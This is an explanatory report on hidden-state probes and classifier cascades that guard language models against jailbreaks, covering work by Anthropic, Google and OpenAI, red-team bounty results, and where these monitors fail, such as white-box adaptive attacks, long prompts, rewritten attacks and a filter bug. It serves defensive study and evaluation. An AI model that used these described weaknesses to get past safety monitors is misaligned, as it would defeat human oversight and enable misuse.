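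TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from about 65% to about 5% across 12 known attacks on four open models. It raised the false positive rate on XSTest by 1.5 percentage points and added about 5 milliseconds of delay per token. It usually stopped a jailbreak within 18 to 33 tokens, although one kind of attack took an average of 86 tokens to stop.

Without the judge, false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points instead of 1.0. The software consulted the judge on about one in two XSTest questions and about one in 17 everyday instructions. So suspicious-sounding requests still affected the hidden-state score, and the judge, which reads the text, corrected most of the errors.

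Requiring more tokens for an alarm also reduces false positives but lets more attacks succeed. With one token instead of three, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 2% of the time instead of 5%, but false positives rose by 8.9 percentage points instead of 1.5. With five tokens, false positives rose by only 0.8 points, but attacks succeeded 10% of the time.

Liu and colleagues didn't test TrajGuard against an attacker who has white-box access and adapts to it, and they call this an open challenge. Such an attacker would have to keep the hidden states looking harmless throughout the answer or get the judge to classify the text as safe. This may be harder than disguising the end of a prompt, but the successful attacks on JBShield and HiddenDetect are a reason to test TrajGuard this way before relying on it.

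## Hidden-state probes in deployed AI systems

Users of a closed model lack the white-box access that attackers used to defeat JBShield and similar detectors. But a detector in a deployed system has to check a huge number of harmless conversations without stopping many of them or making every answer much more expensive. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all run probes on real traffic.

### Anthropic's text classifiers

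Anthropic started with filters that read only text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, fine-tuned one language model to check prompts and another to check answers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules describing permitted content, such as school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as ways of acquiring restricted chemicals. Another language model wrote training examples from these rules, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. The answer filter gives a score at every token, so the software can stop an answer partway through.

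The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to them.

Anthropic's researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. The attackers knew how the system was built but saw only the text it produced. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's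 website, which made it too strict to release.

A more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks had targeted the stricter prototype, not this version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

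### A probe in front of a larger classifier

Some attacks got past the two filters because one checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, and an answer can look harmless without its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but used about 50% more compute.

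To reduce the cost, they divided the work into stages. A linear probe reads the hidden states from every layer while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

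Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the answer continues. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without causing many refusals, because an alarm only triggers a further check.

The probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the more computationally demanding classifier.

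The two stages also make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe by itself did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Together they did better than either alone, and better than a pair of text classifiers, whose scores agreed more closely. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same exchanges they used for the test, which would normally overstate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

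### Combining scores over a long answer

Like TrajGuard, the system combines scores from many tokens before it acts. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens. In use, the system keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

The training labels cause another problem, because each label describes a whole exchange but the probe has to score it as it develops. If an answer becomes harmful only halfway through, ordinary training would also teach the probe to raise its score during the harmless first half. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token t by

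w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j),

where z is the averaged score. Suppose a harmful exchange has just two scores, −3 for its harmless opening and 2 for its harmful ending. The opening gets a weight of 0.7% and the ending gets 99.3%, so the training barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula gives most of the weight to the highest score, which is where a false alarm would occur.

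#### Long prompts

A probe that works well on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this when they trained probes to recognise requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini accepts around a million tokens, enough for several codebases, and an attacker can put a short harmful request among them.

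The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each token of a 200-token harmful request scores 5, and each token of harmless text scores −1. In a 1,000-token prompt containing the request, the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average would solve this, but longer prompts would then be more likely to trigger a false alarm, as happens when a guard model checks a long input in pieces.

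Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

score = max over stretches of (Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j),

where v_j is the score of token j and a_j is a weight that the probe learns. The table compares it with other methods. Another language model had rewritten the attacks in the last column to disguise them.

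| Method | Attacks in long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
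| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The ten-token method performed similarly on long prompts after training only on short ones.

No method did well on the rewritten attacks, even though these were not fully adaptive. The other model rewrote each attack only once, without feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

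They also tested a two-threshold system in which the probe allows prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks an exchange without the second classifier. When the Gemini probe sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. One such combination beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

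Google has since drawn on these findings to put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The error rates in the table come from test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes interrupt real users.

### False alarms in a million requests

Researchers often set a detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts, as in the main tests of RTV and MTK. A company that blocked every flagged prompt would then stop 50,000 of every million harmless requests. In a shadow deployment during December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 500 requests per million. In a shadow deployment, the system scores real conversations without affecting them.

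The 500 include any real attacks the system caught, so at most 500 are false alarms. If 100 of the million requests were attacks and each detector caught 95 of them, about one in five of the production system's alarms would be genuine, compared with about one in 530 of the research detector's.

A 5% false positive rate is acceptable for the first stage of a cascade. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, about as much as a typical research detector would flag, and the second stage reduced those 55,000 escalations per million to 500 refusals. Many detectors that look impractical on their own might therefore work as a first stage if a good enough classifier follows.

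Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. Two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. Adding the probe therefore mainly lowered the cost.

### What the attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems in turn, trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The cost column is relative to the oldest design.

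| System | High-risk attacks found | Per thousand attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

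In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find. It didn't get the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computation, which fits the table, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The ranking by robustness is much less certain than the compute figures because it rests on very few successful attacks. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 1.7 high-risk attacks, with about a 48% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through.

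Bounty hunters may not be the strongest attackers either. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A successful attack can still give the attacker poor information. Two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the size of the loss varied, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that lower the score less.

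#### What the attackers could see

The bounty hunters had access to the defended model through Anthropic's API, but did not have white-box access to the model or the probe. For the last two systems, they also received practice questions with marking schemes.

White-box attackers got past JBShield in about half of cases and past HiddenDetect in most. Those rates can't be compared with one success in 198,000 attempts, because the number of attempts, the attackers' access and the definition of success all differ. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. This is plausible if the attacker sees only text, but the academic tests show that it doesn't hold for one with white-box access. Nobody has published such a test of Anthropic's probe, so much of its apparent strength could come from keeping the weights private.

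### Safeguards in the 2026 system cards

In July 2026, OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to two of its three GPT-5.6 models. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a universal jailbreak for the previous release, GPT-5.5, in six hours, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

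OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on the largest model, Sol, block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This figure doesn't show how much of the blocked activity was harmful. The card also says the safeguards can hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes activation classifiers that, in higher-risk uses, monitor the model as it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the software stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing wrong, so a false alarm may cause only a short wait.

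OpenAI also runs all conversations through a two-stage monitor. Fast classifiers, some of which read hidden states, first check for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A reasoning model then checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. The classifiers detect topics, whereas Anthropic trained its probe to detect harm.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI had also retrained the model to resist jailbreaks, so the probes may not be the only cause of the improvement.

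Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks. They had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, so they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak obtains and how far it weakens the model's abilities. OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and the company then added protections against them. Much of the internal testing used the model's private reasoning and the text of the safeguard policies, which outsiders couldn't see. This extra access may explain why only the internal testers succeeded, and it suggests that the safeguards held against the firms partly because this information was secret.

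Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for both says that Fable, the general-use version, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 also covered chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on building advanced AI.

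When the highest-risk classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, some versions of Claude switch to an older model instead of refusing. Anthropic estimates that this happens in less than 5% of cases, according to the newsletter Natural20. That upper limit is 100 times the weapons classifier's 0.05% refusal rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an answer from an older model is a smaller loss than a refusal, and classifiers of this kind may read text, hidden states or both. Still, a safeguard that covers more subjects should flag more requests, especially if it covers cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

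### Objections

The published results cover few subjects. Anthropic's tests cover weapons that could cause mass casualties, and Kramár and colleagues' main tests cover cyberattacks. The low refusal rate depends on this narrow focus, because most people never ask about anything close to a nerve agent. A probe for fraud or harassment would have to separate harmful requests from a much larger number of harmless ones. The Gemini study examined only prompts, so it doesn't show whether its probes could catch an answer that becomes harmful partway through.

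Developers also run most of the tests, choose the questions and decide what counts as a success. In Sharma and colleagues' study, many of the highest-scoring reports gained marks through very long answers or harmless-sounding versions of the questions, so the scores probably overstated the harm. A strict definition of success can understate the harm by leaving out attacks that would still help someone. Outside testing reduces this problem, but OpenAI itself published the results from SecureBio and the four firms and set the criteria that the firms' jailbreaks had to meet.

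Ordinary software faults can matter as much as the classifier. One apparent universal jailbreak in 2025 worked because a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged the answer. Probes also need regular maintenance. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because the patterns in the hidden states differ.

More cautious safeguards also hinder the people they are meant to protect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the new checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both reduce some of this disruption by giving approved users broader access, so the protection depends partly on checking who those users are.

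The probe and the second classifier don't protect a model whose weights are public, because users can leave them out, just as they can leave out steering or a logit-level defence.
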